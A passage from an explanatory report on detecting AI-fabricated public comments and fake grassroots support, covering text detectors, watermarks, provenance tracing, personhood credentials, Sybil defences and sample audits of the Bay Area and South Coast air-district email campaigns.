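Single fox8 messages were hard to classify, even for the new detectors. Averaging the scores of all an account's messages made classification much easier, because errors on individual messages partly cancel out. Twenty messages per account were enough for an AUC of about 0.97. Longer messages were also easier to classify. On the impersonation data, the best detector's AUC rose from 0.92 for messages under 50 characters to 0.99 for those over 150.

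A detector can also score well on familiar data and fail elsewhere. The team trained one on an older collection, made mostly by having models rephrase real posts. It scored 0.97 on that collection but 0.58 on individual fox8 messages. The near-perfect result for whole fox8 accounts may not carry over to other bots either, because the fox8 bots used 2023 technology and were already identifiable from the ChatGPT refusals they had posted. Text from the larger of the two models in the study was harder to detect than text from the smaller one, and the best detector scored only 0.73 in Chinese. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their detectors to ban accounts automatically.

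Public comments are harder to trace because most people send only one. A defender can't average twenty comments from the same supporter and has to combine comments from different supporters instead.

### The limits of detection

Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Let *d* be the largest difference between the probability that a machine produces a text of some kind and the probability that a person does, over every possible way of sorting texts into kinds. If *d* is 0, people and machines write identically, and if it is 1, their writing never overlaps. In 2023 Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues at the University of Maryland proved a ceiling on any detector:

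AUC ≤ ½ + *d* − *d*²/2

With *d* = 0.2, no detector can score above 0.68. As models get better at imitating people, *d* shrinks and the maximum score falls towards 0.5.

Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, also at Maryland, replied that the ceiling rises again when a detector can examine more text from the same source. A campaign may therefore be detectable even if no single message is. For *n* independent messages, a standard inequality shows that the difference between the two sources is at least 1 − (1 − *d*²)^(*n*/2). With *d* = 0.2 and a hundred messages, the difference is at least 0.87, and the best possible detector would have an AUC of at least 0.93. That detector would need an exact model of how both sources write, which no real detector has.

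### Watermarks and pooling

An AI provider can make its text easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they often have several plausible choices for the next one. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a favoured list and the rest, then makes the model somewhat more likely to choose from the favoured list. The lists change from token to token, so no particular word becomes noticeably common. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count how many of the text's tokens came from the favoured ones.

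The test compares that count with what chance would produce:

z = (g − cT) / √(Tc(1 − c))

Here *T* is the number of tokens, *g* is the number from the favoured lists, and *c* is the share expected by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of favoured tokens, and the bottom is the typical size of a random fluctuation.

Suppose *c* is 0.5 and a watermarked comment has 50 tokens, 30 of them favoured. Chance would give 25, with a typical fluctuation of about 3.5, so *z* is 5/3.5, or about 1.4. About one in ten unmarked comments would score as high by luck, so the result is nearly useless on its own. Pooling 100 such comments gives 5,000 tokens, 3,000 of them favoured. The surplus grows a hundredfold, to 500, but the typical fluctuation grows only tenfold, to about 35. The pooled *z* is therefore about 14, too high for chance to be a plausible explanation.

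| Comments pooled | *z* if all carry the watermark | *z* if one in five does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 14 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 8.9 |

The calculation is valid only if the defender chooses the group without looking at the watermark scores. Picking the 100 highest-scoring comments out of 10,000 that people wrote unaided would give a pooled *z* of about 27, even though none of them is watermarked. The defender could instead group comments by arrival time or by the coordination networks described earlier before running the test. The defender also needs to remove repeated passages. If 100 comments contain the same paragraph and it scores high by chance, the test counts that score 100 times.

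Watermarks of this general kind are coming into wide use. Anthropic announced in August that text from future Claude models would carry one (*How Claude's text watermark works*, 2026). According to IT-Online, it is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. SynthID-Text runs candidate tokens through knockout rounds scored with a secret key instead of using one favoured list, but a detector still gathers a little evidence from each token. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026) explains that the mark cannot identify a person, an organisation or a chat. A positive result would therefore point to Claude, but not to whoever was using it.

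Anthropic's help page lists regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers and independent researchers among those who can apply to use the detector. An agency with a suspicious docket could therefore apply to run the detector on it.

However, the comments in the worked example might carry no watermark, because the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking AI content does not require one in texts under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Pooling a hundred unmarked comments would not make a watermark detectable. But a fabricator who requests fifty comments at once, as the Kenyan operator did, would get one response of perhaps 2,500 tokens. If the threshold applies to the whole response, that text could be marked, and the mark might survive after the fabricator splits it into separate posts.

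Fabricators can also remove a watermark. Raschka, a machine learning researcher, notes that moderate to heavy rewriting by another, unmarked model would remove it. The watermarking researcher Jonas Geiping told Search Engine Journal that not every paraphrase succeeds, and that a long document needs more than a light rewrite. Fabricators can avoid watermarking altogether by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a watermark. The absence of a watermark is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the text.

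### AI-written does not mean fake

Genuine supporters use the same tools. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release that a person drafted could carry the watermark even if Claude only tidied or translated it. A hundred tenants who each asked Claude to translate their own objection could produce the same pooled score of 14 as one operator who invented a hundred tenants. People who write in a second language, or who find formal letters difficult, may well use AI more than others. If so, a regulator that discarded every machine-written comment would ignore many of the people it most needs to hear from.

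California's Senate Bill 1159, which the legislature passed in August 2026, prohibits knowingly using AI to make it seem that a real person contacted a government agency. People may still use a chatbot to improve their own letters, as long as they write about as often as an ordinary person would, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists a protection signed that September making clear that public comments at local government meetings must come from real people.

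An honest AI can report that a group of comments very probably passed through Claude, or that a detector scored them as machine-written. It should not call the comments fake on either basis without evidence about the people named on them.

### What the EU now requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of new AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, as far as is technically feasible. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a guide by the Irish law firm William Fry. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms.

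According to the guide, the Act has no exemption for short text such as comments, but it does exempt tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. The 200-token threshold therefore depends on the voluntary code. Because of the editing exemption, a comment spell-checked with AI may be marked or unmarked, depending on the provider's design.

Users who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest also have a duty, generally in force since August, to disclose that AI generated it. Mondaq's *Yes, August 2 Still Matters* notes an exemption for text that has had human review or editorial control, provided someone takes editorial responsibility for it. It isn't clear that a comment to a regulator counts as informing the public, and a fabricator who invents citizens is unlikely to label the text. In practice, the provider's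 duty to mark text is more useful to a defender because it doesn't depend on the fabricator's cooperation.

California's requirement is narrower. SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September, requires providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio. *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (National Law Review, 2026) does not list text among the covered formats.

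### Which account sent it

Images and other files can carry stronger evidence than a statistical pattern. C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is a standard for attaching a signed record to a file. The record can include what created the file and how it was later edited. A camera or program signs the record with a private cryptographic key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check whether the file or the record has changed since. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports that Claude will use C2PA for supported image files.

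If a fake supporter's profile picture still has its content credentials, a record of its origin attached to the file, a defender may be able to show that an AI generated it. But screenshots don't keep this record and many uploads remove it, so both honest and dishonest images often arrive without one. Text pasted into a comment form has no file to attach a record to. Content credentials therefore work best for people who want others to verify their work. A campaign group could sign the video it asks members to share so that anyone could check where it came from.

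Platforms know much more than the public does about the accounts that post messages. They can see network addresses, devices, phone numbers and login times, any of which may connect accounts that look unrelated. In November 2025, X began to publish a small part of this information. Its profiles now show the country or region where an account appears to be based, when it joined, and how many times it has changed its username. Users quickly found popular accounts that posed as American political supporters but appeared to operate from other continents.

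A location label can expose a false claim about where someone lives, but it is weak evidence of anything else. The label can be wrong if the person has recently traveled or uses a virtual private network, which routes a connection through another country. Many people, such as the Iranian exiles who filled European broadcasters' comment pages, also have good reasons to speak about a country they no longer live in. And a label would not expose an American firm that invents American supporters.

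Unlike platforms, AI companies can see the instructions behind a text as well as the text itself, and they may see one customer generating posts for dozens of supposedly unrelated people. In the Kenyan case, Anthropic could read the operator's request for posts that sounded spontaneous, whereas a detector would have had to infer the plan from style or timing.

Usage logs can also help with tracing in the other direction. Someone who finds a suspicious comment could ask a provider to look for it among the texts its model has produced. Trokhymovych and colleagues mention this approach, called retrieval, among existing detection methods. Retrieval requires the provider to keep and search users' conversations, which many innocent users would dislike.

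Each company sees only the use of its own models, and no company keeps logs of an open-weight model running on someone else's computer. The customer in the logs may be a contractor who never mentions the client. Outsiders also have to take much of a threat report on trust, because companies seldom publish the conversations it relies on. A log alone cannot show whether anyone posted the text, so Anthropic's finding is more useful because it covers both the instructions and the fake accounts that shared the results.

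### Who organised and paid for it: the Bay Area emails

In 2023 the Bay Area Air District, which regulates air pollution around San Francisco, adopted a rule to phase out gas water heaters. People can keep a working heater, but most replacements would have to emit no nitrogen oxides, which usually means an electric heat pump. Board members later received emails that appeared to come from residents and asked for more study of the economic effects of the district's rules.

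The emails went to board members privately, so outsiders could not examine them as they had examined the net neutrality comments. The Energy and Policy Institute, a group that monitors the fossil fuel and utility industries, obtained 85 of them through a public records request. According to the Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026), the San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people who said they had not agreed to the emails sent in their names. Anthony Clewis of San Pablo called the email in his name "forged". The Sierra Club, an environmental group, has a stake in the story because it campaigned for the rule, but the Los Angeles Times also reported the ten denials.

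The sender of the emails was easier to find than the sponsor. They were sent on behalf of the Common Sense Coalition through Speak4, a platform that advertises custom letters written with AI. Mary Nichols, a former chair of the state's air regulator, wrote in a Los Angeles Times opinion article that the coalition is a project of the Bay Area Council. The Council is a business group whose members include Chevron, Phillips 66 and the Western States Petroleum Association. A board member who saw only a resident's name on an email would not have known about any of these connections.

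The group behind the campaign denied using AI. Advocates for the rule nevertheless call it an AI campaign, while Canary Media, an energy news site, says such comments "may or may not have been AI-generated". That a platform sells an AI feature is poor evidence that a particular client used it. But if the residents never agreed to send the emails, as they say, the support was counterfeit even if an employee wrote every word.

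*Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026), an October 2026 article for the climate news site DeSmog, used lobbying disclosures to show that Chevron had given the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of the year. The Council was campaigning against the rule at the time. Chevron did not respond to a request for comment. Rufus Jeffris, a senior vice president at the Council, did not answer questions about what the payment was for. In a statement, Jeffris blamed "onerous mandates" on oil refining for California's high fuel costs and said that the Council preferred incentives and market-based solutions.

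The disclosures show that Chevron funded the Council while it was fighting the rule, but they do not show that Chevron paid for the emails. Advocates were already demanding an investigation of the emails in March, before the second quarter began. Chevron could have paid earlier or reimbursed the cost later, but only the organisations' own records could show whether it did.

An AI could have done some of this work, but other parts depended on people with access or authority.

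| What investigators needed to know | Where the evidence came from | What an AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| What the emails contained | Public records request | Draft the request and read the results |
| Whether the named people had sent them | Residents' answers to reporters | Help contact people, but not answer for them |
| Who ran the campaign | The platform, the coalition and its parent group | Match names across emails, websites and filings |
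| Who funded the parent group | Lobbying disclosures | Search the filings once they are public |
| What the money paid for | Still unknown; probably contracts and invoices | Analyse them if someone hands them over or a court orders it |
| Where the residents' details came from | Still unknown; probably the campaign's files | The same |

AI is most helpful in the middle of the table, where the evidence is public but scattered. It could check the names in every new lobbying disclosure against those behind recent comment campaigns, a tedious job that few newsrooms can afford to do continuously. It cannot force a company to open its files, as the New York Attorney General's office could in the net neutrality case. Some human investigators also pose as potential clients to learn how a platform finds its names, which an honest AI cannot do.

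Even when an organiser comes forward, the campaign's methods may stay hidden. In a similar Southern California campaign, public affairs consultant Matt Klink took credit for sending the regulator 20,000 comments through the platform CiviClick. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denied that the campaign had used AI but told the Los Angeles Times that he could not share how it had generated the comments or found the people named on them.

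Supporters of the Bay Area rule were organised too. Sierra Club's *A Breath of Fresh Air. Bay Area Residents Win Again* (2026) reports that they produced 9,394 petition signatures, 1,262 personalised messages and 10,000 phone calls. A similarity detector might flag many of those messages, but the Sierra Club ran the campaign under its own name. Reyes-Velarde's *New deadline for phaseout of gas water heaters*, published by CalMatters, reports that the board voted 16–1 on 4 November to delay the phase-out until January 2028 and add exemptions.

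Agencies can make comments easier to trace by changing how they accept them. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Bay Area district may replace its email system with a submission website. An agency could use such a site to record when each comment arrived and which service sent it, and to ask who organised it. SB 1159 also authorises agencies to use verification tools to check for AI.

### Tracing the claim instead of the sender

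A defender who cannot identify a sponsor may still be able to find out where an argument came from. In *Design Sketches* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might prepare for advanced AI, proposes a general system for this called provenance tracing. A reader could open a tree of sources for a claim in an article, a post or a chatbot's answer, and trace the claim back to the original data or judgement.

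The system would first break documents into claims and note whether each was new or borrowed, and whether it was factual or an opinion. It would then trace citations backwards, estimating the likely source where a text gave none. Another part would score the reliability of each link, looking for conflicts of interest and for circular citations, in which sources support a claim only by citing each other. Public databases would store the results so nobody had to repeat the work. People could also endorse or dispute individual links.

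The main benefit against counterfeit consensus would be counting sources instead of voices. If the 85 Bay Area emails all made the same request, and that request had first appeared in a coalition briefing, the tree would connect 85 apparent judgements to a single document. A board member could then treat them as roughly one argument with 85 names attached, as the formula for effective numbers implies for highly correlated voices. The tree could also help readers check whether the argument was sound. The Sierra Club objected that the emails rested on a false premise, because the district already had to analyse the economic effects of its rules. A link to that legal requirement would let a reader check the objection without trusting the Sierra Club.

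Fabricated messages can also create circular citations. A newspaper might report "growing concern among residents" based on fabricated emails, and the next batch of emails might cite the newspaper, making each look better supported. Someone reading only the article or only the emails would be unlikely to notice, but a map of their sources would show the loop.

Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle to building such a system, but warns that language models' mistakes could accumulate along a chain. If a model identifies each link correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five links in a chain right only 77% of the time. Guessed links are especially risky because two people can reach the same argument separately, and a system that treats this as copying would mislabel independent supporters as followers. The system would have to keep guesses visibly separate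 from citations. Forethought also expects early versions to struggle to attract users, since the system makes most sense at a large scale, although parts of it could be useful alone.

A public comment is easier to trace than most claims because it belongs to a limited collection with dates. A defender could start by searching one docket, and the press releases, template letters and news articles that came before it, for the earliest appearance of each argument. That would often show who supplied the words, but not whether the people who repeated them agreed with them or even existed.

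## Can supporters be certified as real, separate people?

Cryptography can show that every supporter is a different person without revealing anyone's name, if someone trustworthy has checked each person once. Detection and tracing rely on flaws in suspicious messages, which become rarer as fabricators' tools improve. Certification instead gives real people a way to prove that they exist, so better writing doesn't help a fabricator. However, honest people have to obtain this proof, and some of them can't.

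### Why somebody has to check

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) shows why a website cannot certify on its own that supporters are real, separate people. The paper models computers that know each other only through the messages they exchange, with no central authority to confirm who is behind each identity. The model otherwise favours the defender, since every message arrives and nobody can break the encryption. Douceur still proved that one party can pose as many unless all participants have nearly equal resources and everyone tests every identity at the same time, conditions that no large system could meet.

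The proof starts from the fact that two strangers can show they are separate only by doing something that one person could not do alone. Suppose a consultation website makes each commenter's device solve a puzzle that takes a cheap phone ten minutes. A fabricator with 1,000 times that computing power can solve 1,000 puzzles at once and appear as 1,000 people. If commenters can solve the puzzle at any time, even a fabricator with one cheap phone can solve 144 a day, or 8,640 over a 60-day comment period. The agency could prevent that by making everyone comment in the same ten minutes, but few people would take part.

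Vouching fails too if nobody has checked the people who vouch. If the website accepts anyone whom five existing members recommend, five colluding members can recommend an unlimited number of invented people.

Putting a cost on each identity therefore limits a fabricator only to as many identities as their budget allows. Websites that check phone numbers or internet addresses also rely on an authority, because some organisation issues them, but one person can acquire many. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate fake identities completely, yet Douceur offers no way to ensure that each party gets exactly one identity. Douceur notes that the usual solutions for human beings involve some contact in the physical world, which the model leaves out.

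### How a personhood credential works

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes verifying people in person once and relying on cryptography after that. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person, and it need not reveal who that person is. The design relies on AI being unable to pass as a human in person or to break modern cryptography.

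A person first enrols with an issuer, which could be a government, a charity or a company. The issuer checks that the person exists and hasn't enrolled before, perhaps by examining a passport, scanning an iris or asking existing members to vouch for them. The person's phone then creates two linked numbers, called keys. It keeps the private key secret and sends the public key to the issuer, which adds it to a list of valid credentials. The issuer can prevent a second enrolment by recording that a particular passport has been used, without recording which key its holder registered.

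When a website later requires proof, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement here is "I hold the private key that matches one of the public keys on this list." The proof shows that the visitor is on the list, but not which entry is theirs.

One person could still comment a thousand times, because the website couldn't tell that the thousand proofs came from the same key. The phone therefore also sends a tag, which cryptographers call a nullifier. In a simple version:

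tag = H(private key, name of the forum)

Here H is a one-way function: the same inputs always give the same output, but nobody can work back from the output to the inputs. A person who returns to a forum produces the same tag, but in another forum their tag looks unrelated. The zero-knowledge proof also covers the tag, so a user can't make one up. Adler and colleagues compare this to electronic cash, where similar numbers stop people from spending a coin twice.

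Suppose a city consults its residents about new bus lanes and accepts credentials from one issuer. Eight thousand residents send one comment each. A fabricator has an AI write 50,000 more and persuades 19 friends to help. The group has 20 private keys between them, so it can produce only 20 tags, however many comments it sends. The city receives 58,000 comments with 8,020 different tags and counts 8,020 people. The city doesn't need to work out which comments an AI wrote, and it never learns anybody's name. If the proof also covers the text of a comment, a campaign website that forwards the comment can't change the wording.

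The count is less exact if the city accepts several issuers, because one person may hold a credential from each. With three issuers, the fabricator's group could produce 60 tags. In general, *t* tags from *k* issuers represent at least *t*/*k* people. Adler and colleagues still prefer several issuers to one, because a sole issuer would have too much power over who can take part.

Under a system like this, the 19-year-old who submitted more than 7.7 million comments to the net neutrality docket would have produced one tag. The lead generators could not have used names from a data breach, because a name is useless without the matching private key.

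The issuer certifies only that a distinct person holds the credential, not that the holder wrote the comment, believes it or reached that opinion independently. In the formula for effective numbers, credentials make *n* reliable but leave *r* unknown. They therefore defend well against invented people and borrowed names, but poorly against opinions supplied by someone else. They also don't prove that a commenter lives in the city, unless the issuer enrols only residents or the holder adds a separate proof of address.

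### Using friendships instead of documents

A social platform can estimate which accounts are real from the links between them, without issuing credentials. A fabricator can create a million accounts and link them to each other, but real people must accept any links to their own accounts. If few do, there will be few links between the fake accounts and the real ones.

Defenders look for the bridge with random walks, which start at one account and repeatedly move to a randomly chosen friend. Let *g* be the number of links between real and fake accounts, *w* the number of steps in a walk and *n* the number of real users. For a walk that starts at a random real account:

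probability of crossing into the fake part ≤ *gw*/*n*

With 1,000 such links, ten steps and a million real users, the probability is at most 1%. With 100,000 links, the upper limit rises to 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, in *SybilLimit*, built a test on this idea that lets one user decide whether to accept another. Both send out many short walks, and the first user accepts the second if two of their walks end on the same link. A further rule limits how many newcomers can get in through any one walk. The number of fakes accepted for each link to a real user then grows only with log *n*, however many fakes exist. In experiments on networks of about a million people, it was roughly ten:

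accepted fakes ≈ 10 × links from fakes to real users

The fabricator would need around 100,000 links to get as many fakes accepted as there are real users. Under the team's previous method, 500 would have been enough. Yu and colleagues also proved that no method based solely on how quickly walks spread through a network can reduce the number of accepted fakes per link towards zero.

*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, by Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, describes SybilRank, a method designed for the platform itself to use. The platform assigns some trust to accounts it knows are real. Each account then shares its trust equally among its friends, and the process repeats for a few rounds. The platform stops before trust has spread evenly, divides each account's trust by its number of friends, and ranks the accounts by the result. Little trust will have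 crossed the few friendships between real and fake accounts, so most fakes end up near the bottom.

On Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users, about 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts deserved suspension. Only about 5% of the accounts that users reported were fake. But around 20,000 of the lowest-ranked accounts did not deserve suspension, which is why Cao and colleagues wanted people to inspect accounts before the platform acted.

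These methods avoid Douceur's result by assuming that fabricators find it hard to win real people's trust. That assumption fails on many platforms. Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues (2015), in *Íntegro*, reported that sellers would connect fake accounts with 1,000 users for $26 or less. At that price, 100,000 links would cost about $2,600. Yu and colleagues meant links that reflect real-world trust, and accepting a stranger's friend request is weak evidence of that.

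In a later comparison at Tuenti, only 43% of the 20,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest were fake, compared with 95% for Íntegro, a system proposed by Boshmaf and colleagues. Íntegro predicts which real users are likely to accept requests from fakes and gives their links less weight. Fabricators can't change how those users behave, as they easily can with their own fake accounts. *Friend or Faux* (2020) also uses real people's reactions. Its method looks at who receives a new account's friend requests and how they respond. On Facebook, it separated fake from real newcomers with an AUC above 0.9 after only a few requests.

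Real people can also look fake. If a group has few links to everyone else, as recent immigrants might, little trust reaches its members. Choosing trusted accounts from many communities reduces this problem. A government agency usually can't use these methods, because it doesn't know who the friends of the people sending it comments are.

### Deployment in late 2026

World, formerly Worldcoin, is the best-known private issuer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded it. (*Personhood credentials* endorses no particular system, though several of its lead authors worked at OpenAI or Microsoft.) People receive a World ID after a device called the Orb scans their irises. According to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman-Backed World Turns 3*, World had more than 39 million users in July 2026, over 18 million of them verified by an Orb, and had issued more than 475 million proofs.

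Eighteen million people is about 0.2% of the world's population, and growth seems to have slowed. ZDNet Korea reported in January that World had verified 17.75 million people by the end of 2025, adding one every 3.6 seconds that year. At that pace, it would have added nearly five million more by July. The World ID app is now available in over 150 countries, but people still have to visit an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

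Zoom, Tinder, DocuSign and Okta have integrated World ID, so their users can prove they are real people, but this doesn't mean they have to. Singal reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026) that World has also moved into banking with tools that combine credentials, checks that a live person is present, and verification of AI agents.

A related tool is the digital identity wallet, an app for storing and presenting official documents, which EU law requires every member state to offer by 24 December 2026. Only three of the 27 had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that a Latvian official has since said practically no country will meet the deadline. Sweden expects to release its wallet in 2028 at the earliest, according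 to Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe’s rollout picture remains uneven*. In November the European Commission did not yet list any national wallet as certified, and Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* quotes an industry executive who thinks meeting all the formal requirements could take until late 2027.

The law requires certain private companies to accept wallets by 24 December 2027, and separate rules cover public bodies and very large online platforms. But using a wallet is voluntary, and people who decline must not be put at a disadvantage, according to Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026). A public body that ignored comments from people without wallets might break that rule.

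A wallet isn't automatically a personhood credential either. It can let people prove they are over 18 without revealing their name or date of birth, but counting anonymous commenters also requires each person to have a different pseudonym on each forum. Germany plans to launch its wallet on 2 January 2027 without pseudonymous logins. A study for the country's consumer federation found that services could link a user's activities by pooling the signed data they receive, according to Biometric Update's *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap*. Adler and colleagues require a personhood credential system to prevent such linking even when services and issuers collude.

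### Selling, lending and stealing

A fabricator who can't invent credentials may try to rent them. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever one credential can unlock unlimited accounts, much as spammers pay people tiny sums to solve the puzzles websites use to block bots. They propose limiting how often each credential can be used. In the bus lane consultation, a rented credential adds only one tag, so 5,000 fake supporters would require 5,000 people willing to rent out theirs. Adler and colleagues also argue that people will be reluctant to give up their only credential.

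This is more convincing for selling a credential than for lending one. Someone who never comments on bus lanes loses nothing by lending their credential for one consultation about them, and the resulting tag is as valid as any other. The lead generators of 2017 already had the customers they would need for such a scheme. Today a similar firm could offer a discounted film to anyone who approves a comment on their phone. It would have to ask its customers, which nearly all the 2017 firms failed to do, but many would probably tap "approve" without reading the comment.

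An issuer that protects privacy by keeping no record of who holds which key can't tell which one to cancel when somebody reports a theft. Short expiry dates limit the damage, but everybody has to renew more often. Replacement keys also create a loophole, because a new key produces a new tag. Somebody could comment, report a lost phone and comment again, unless the city accepts only credentials issued before the consultation opened.

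Lending a credential to an AI agent is harder to judge. Adler and colleagues see a benefit in letting an agent prove that a real person stands behind it, and World has outlined such checks. The person still counts only once. But someone might tell an agent to support whatever a favourite party proposes, and the agent could then comment on a hundred consultations that its owner has never heard of. Each comment would carry a valid tag from a real, consenting person, and the city could not tell it from one that somebody had thought about for an hour.

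### Exclusion, privacy and power

In 2024, Adler and colleagues cited a figure of about 850 million people without an official identity document. A consultation on asylum rules that counted only people with government-backed credentials would miss many of those the rules affect most. Issuers can reach some of them through biometrics or personal vouching, though someone with two separate social circles might get two credentials by vouching. An agency can also accept uncertified comments and report them separately. This lets people without credentials take part, but Adler and colleagues acknowledge that readers may come to treat every uncertified comment as suspect.

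Biometrics work for nearly everybody, but a person can't replace an iris after a data leak. Encryption and decentralised storage reduce the risk. Several governments have restricted World's data collection, though some have since lifted the restrictions. World published its hardware designs in 2025 so that outsiders could examine them.

Accuracy also becomes harder to maintain as a system grows, because the issuer has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. Suppose a scanner wrongly matches two different people once in ten billion comparisons. The system would turn away about one genuine newcomer in 560 with 18 million people enrolled, and nearly one in ten with a billion enrolled.

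Zero-knowledge proofs give political dissidents some protection, since neither the issuer nor the forum can learn from the credential who wrote a comment. But a browser or internet address may still identify the writer, and people who fear exposure may stay silent even if the cryptography is sound. A hostile government could also refuse to give its critics credentials. Those critics would then need a foreign or private issuer, or forums that still accept comments from people without credentials.

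Whoever issues credentials gains power over everyone who needs one. An issuer can decide which services may use its system, and a dishonest one could create credentials for people who don't exist. According to Blockworks' *Worldchain Token Transparency Filing* (2026), World's software has allowed apps to be charged fees in World's own cryptocurrency since April 2026, but the foundation that runs the protocol had not announced by early October that it was collecting them. Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits, democratic oversight and a choice of issuers. But each additional issuer lets a fabricator obtain one more credential through each accomplice.

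### What is left for the AI to do

An honest AI is more useful for noticing abuse of the system than for checking proofs and counting tags, which ordinary software can do. It could compare the number of credentials an issuer has granted with the population it serves, since 1.2 million credentials in a region of one million people would need an explanation. It could flag 3,000 comments that make the same request and whose proofs arrive within an hour, though these might come from a union meeting rather than a scheme to rent credentials. It could also warn users when a website asks for a passport photo that the credential makes unnecessary, and help people enrol in their own language.

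Privacy protections make tags from different forums look unrelated, so the AI can't detect that the same 3,000 people lend their credentials to every campaign that pays. Weakening the tags to catch them would also expose everyone else's political activity. The AI should therefore report that the bus lane comments came from 8,020 different credentials, without saying how many of their holders support or oppose the plan, since finding that out requires asking them.

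## Can a claim of support be checked by asking a random sample?

A sample audit checks a claim of support by contacting a random sample of the claimed supporters and asking whether they gave their support. A few hundred answers can show roughly what share of the support is genuine, whether the campaign claims 20,000 supporters or 20 million. The auditor doesn't need to know how any fake support was fabricated. The hard part is getting people to answer. When a regulator in Southern California tried to check more than 20,000 comments this way, it got five replies.

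### The South Coast comments

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its staff proposed two rules to shift households from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. Zero-emission models were to make up 30% of sales in 2027 and 90% in 2036, and manufacturers would pay a fee of up to $500 for each gas unit they sold. The staff estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

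Matt Klink, the consultant who hired CiviClick to generate opposition, is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas. In *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored article in Campaigns & Elections, Klink said the campaign needed "real emails from real voters" and that CiviClick had guaranteed its results in advance. Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, said the firm had contacted more than half a million people from its own database, or about 25 people for every message. When the staff amended the rules halfway through, the campaign restarted and collected three times as many emails as in the first round.

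The board usually receives fewer than ten comments on an agenda item. This one drew more than 30,000, according to CalMatters (2025), including the 20,000 from CiviClick. On 6 June 2025 the board rejected the rules 7 to 5. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision, but nobody has shown that they changed a vote, and the board was under other pressure too. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, an early version of the newspaper's story, mentions a federal threat to sue and about 250 people who joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs. In the Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling*, directors who opposed the rules credited those speakers.

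The agency's staff became suspicious of the emails' language and metadata, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. One email thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Canary Media reported that several came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. A service that forwards genuine messages might do the same. The cybersecurity team then contacted 172 of the named senders. Two confirmed they had sent a message, three said they knew nothing about it, and 167 did not reply.

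The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* made the check public in February 2026. Clevinger suggested that the three people might have forgotten, since nearly a year had passed. Klink said the emails were part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, but did not say who had paid for it. The agency said it had too few answers to reach a conclusion. Mary Nichols was less careful, writing in a Los Angeles Times opinion article that "a majority of respondents" had disowned their comments. That is true, but the majority was only three people, which few readers would guess from her wording.

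### What five answers can show

Three out of five is 60%, but a sample that small is compatible with a wide range of true values. An exact 95% interval gives that range, leaving out only values that would make the result very surprising. If 14.7% of all the senders would disown their comments, a random five would include three or more such people only 2.5% of the time. If 94.7% would disown them, a random five would include three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The interval therefore runs from about 15% to 95%, or roughly 3,000 to 19,000 of the 20,000 comments.

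Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the five people who replied as a random sample of all 172. If the 167 who didn't reply all sent their comments, only 3 of the 172 comments were fake, or 2%. If none of them did, 170 were fake, or 99%.

Clevinger's explanation is also hard to rule out with so few answers. If every comment was genuine but one sender in five had forgotten about it, there would be about a 6% chance that three or more of five randomly chosen senders would deny writing to the agency. That chance is small, but too large to justify accusing anyone of fraud. The three denials did justify a larger check, and in March 2026 Nastri told the board that the agency was considering a "more aggressive" one.

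### How many answers are enough

The number of answers an auditor needs depends mainly on how precise the estimate has to be:

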